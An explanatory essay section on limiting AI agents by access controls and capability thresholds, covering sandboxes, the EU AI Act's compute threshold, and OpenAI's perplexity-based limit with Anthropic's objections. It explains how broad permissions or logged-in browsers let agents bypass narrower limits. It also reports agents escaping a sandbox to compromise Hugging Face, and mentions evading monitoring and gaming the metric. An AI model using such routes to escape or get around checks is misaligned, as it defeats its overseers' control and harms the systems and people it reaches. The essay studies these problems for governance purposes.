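The list of 15 includes `code_execute`, and a program can do many of the things that the other permissions control. If the machine that runs the code has a network connection, a short script can make a web request even if the agent lacks `http_request`. If passwords are stored on that machine, the script can use them. Granting one general permission can therefore make the limits in the rest of the list ineffective. Claude Code's designers faced the same problem with users' broad rules for shell commands.

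A browser gives an agent many capabilities at once. If a company gives an agent no payment tool but lets it use a browser in which an employee is logged in to the bank, the agent can still pay anyone the employee can pay. A fresh browser with no saved logins would remove that access, but the agent would also lose access to the employee's calendar and travel bookings.

CapScope limits the shell to named commands and checks each command in a chain separately. But `pytest`, a standard command for running tests, also runs the project's own code, which may do anything. CapScope's command tool also lets an agent search and list files outside the folders it may read. Bouras and colleagues therefore say a sandbox is still necessary. A sandbox with no network connection and no stored passwords prevents the project's code from sending anything out, but it also prevents the agent from downloading a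 missing package.

A sandbox also works only if the agent can't break out. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, warns in *An Alien Mind* that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. If he is right, a company needs to know how capable a model is before it can decide how far to trust its access limits.

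### Computing power as a measure of ability

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the uses listed in Annex III. It places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it defines mainly by whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold for other reasons, such as how many people use them.

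A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for every token (a word or part of one) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over the threshold.

Providers of models above the threshold have to test them (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties don't cap a model's capabilities or determine whether an agent may delete a particular file.

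Before training starts, developers can estimate how much computing power they will use, but the link between computing power and a model's ability is weakening. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that laws on advanced AI largely assume that more pretraining, the first stage of training, produces more able models. Companies have since made models more able by letting them reason for longer when they answer. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* calls computing power an increasingly unreliable measure, but says such policies still have advantages if regulators review the metric regularly.

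Better training methods cause the same problem. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, so one of the best models in the world can fall outside that class. Such a model might still exceed the EU's lower threshold.

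### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

AI companies also set thresholds for particular abilities. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. To test for it, a developer can ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how many succeed.

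OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy work this way. Both are the companies' own commitments, and Pachocki wants them to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies enforce.

Developers have to show that a model is still below a threshold, which is getting harder. Failing most of a demanding test is evidence that a model lacks the ability, but once a model passes nearly everything, the test no longer gives an upper limit on what it can do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how research teams kept building harder tests for this purpose and models had begun to saturate even those by early 2026.

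### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a more general limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, says the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman want the limits to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal doesn't give a number for this threshold, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary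 on the post with the same title, considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. It measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before:

*L = −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)*

*perplexity = e^L*

The text has *N* tokens, and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token *wᵢ*, given the tokens before it. The average *L* is the loss. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would forbid models whose perplexity is below a certain value.

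*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) accepts that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many other tests have become obsolete. Loss also reflects gains that measures of computing power don't capture. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment from METR, which evaluates AI models, that perplexity is a better basis than computing power because so much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

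Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but identified three problems with basing a limit on loss. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details.

Kaplan's first objection is that loss measures only pretraining and misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for solving problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and would have reached the limit first, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

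The measure is also easy to game, because a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less able. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit. An auditor would notice that, but other cases are less clear. A developer might change how it divides text into tokens, or train the model to predict several tokens at once, and reasonable auditors could disagree about whether that is cheating.

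Kaplan's remaining concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

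Pachocki had already acknowledged that loss doesn't measure progress outside pretraining, and that companies' figures are hard to compare. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would be worth having, because it would slow development and give companies a standard they could improve. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so a company could advance very quickly if it broke the limit or the limit was relaxed.

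### Access and ability against the five tests

Access limits do well on test 1 (coverage), at least for safety, because they block even unanticipated actions that need access the agent doesn't have. They also block legitimate work that nobody anticipated, as the 46 gaps in Noyan's ceilings show. On test 2 (agreement), anyone can check whether an agent holds a credential, but deciding which credentials a task needs takes judgement.

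Test 3 (uniform treatment) is harder for capability limits to pass. Permission to send email covers both sending a summary to the boss and leaking information to a stranger, and permission to write code covers both repairing a program and adding a back door. Splitting permissions more finely helps, but someone then has to draw up and maintain a longer list, which has all the usual problems of decision classes. Noyan's permissions even have three risk tiers (deny by default, grant with justification and permit by default) that closely resemble deny, ask and allow.

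What a permission allows can also change without anyone editing it, which matters for test 4 (persistence). For example, an agent with access to a shared folder can open files that people add later. Credentials that expire limit how long such unintended access lasts. On test 5 (gaming), access limits hold up well against planted text but less well against an agent that can find more access for itself.

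Limits on ability hardly distinguish between single decisions. The same model can send an honest email or leak confidential information, and one too weak to do either would be useless as an assistant. Any model that can tidy a folder can also delete the wrong file. Limits on ability make more sense for acts that almost no user should perform, such as making a biological weapon, because blocking them interferes with little legitimate work. Even hacking skills have legitimate uses, since defenders need them to find flaws before attackers do.

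Limits on capabilities also depend on classes, because a company has to decide which capabilities are dangerous and how much help from a model crosses a threshold. Limits based on computing power or perplexity require less of this judgement because both are numbers. But the same number can correspond to very different capabilities from one year to the next, and companies can change a model's perplexity without making it less capable.

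### Using them together

Developers use capability thresholds to decide when stricter rules apply. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons, so it added safeguards, including classifiers that block certain requests and answers. Although the threshold applied to the whole model, the classifiers still had to sort individual conversations.

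Access limits more often come before decision rules and leave fewer decisions for them to cover. Codex's sandbox settles most actions and sends the rest to a reviewer. CapScope can ask the user to approve a single missing permission, although the researchers switched this off for their tests. Systems such as CaMeL and PACT check where information came from, which helps with calls the agent has permission to make. Noyan's scheme can also run without blocking anything, recording each time an agent uses a permission its task didn't seem to need. A company could use those records to correct its list before enforcing it.

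A bank could give the agent that pays suppliers' bills a credential that works only for accounts in the company's register and only up to 5,000 euros a day. The bank would then refuse a payment to any other account, even if a forged bill deceived the agent. The credential can't verify that a registered supplier did the work it billed for, so a person or another rule still has to check that before the agent pays.
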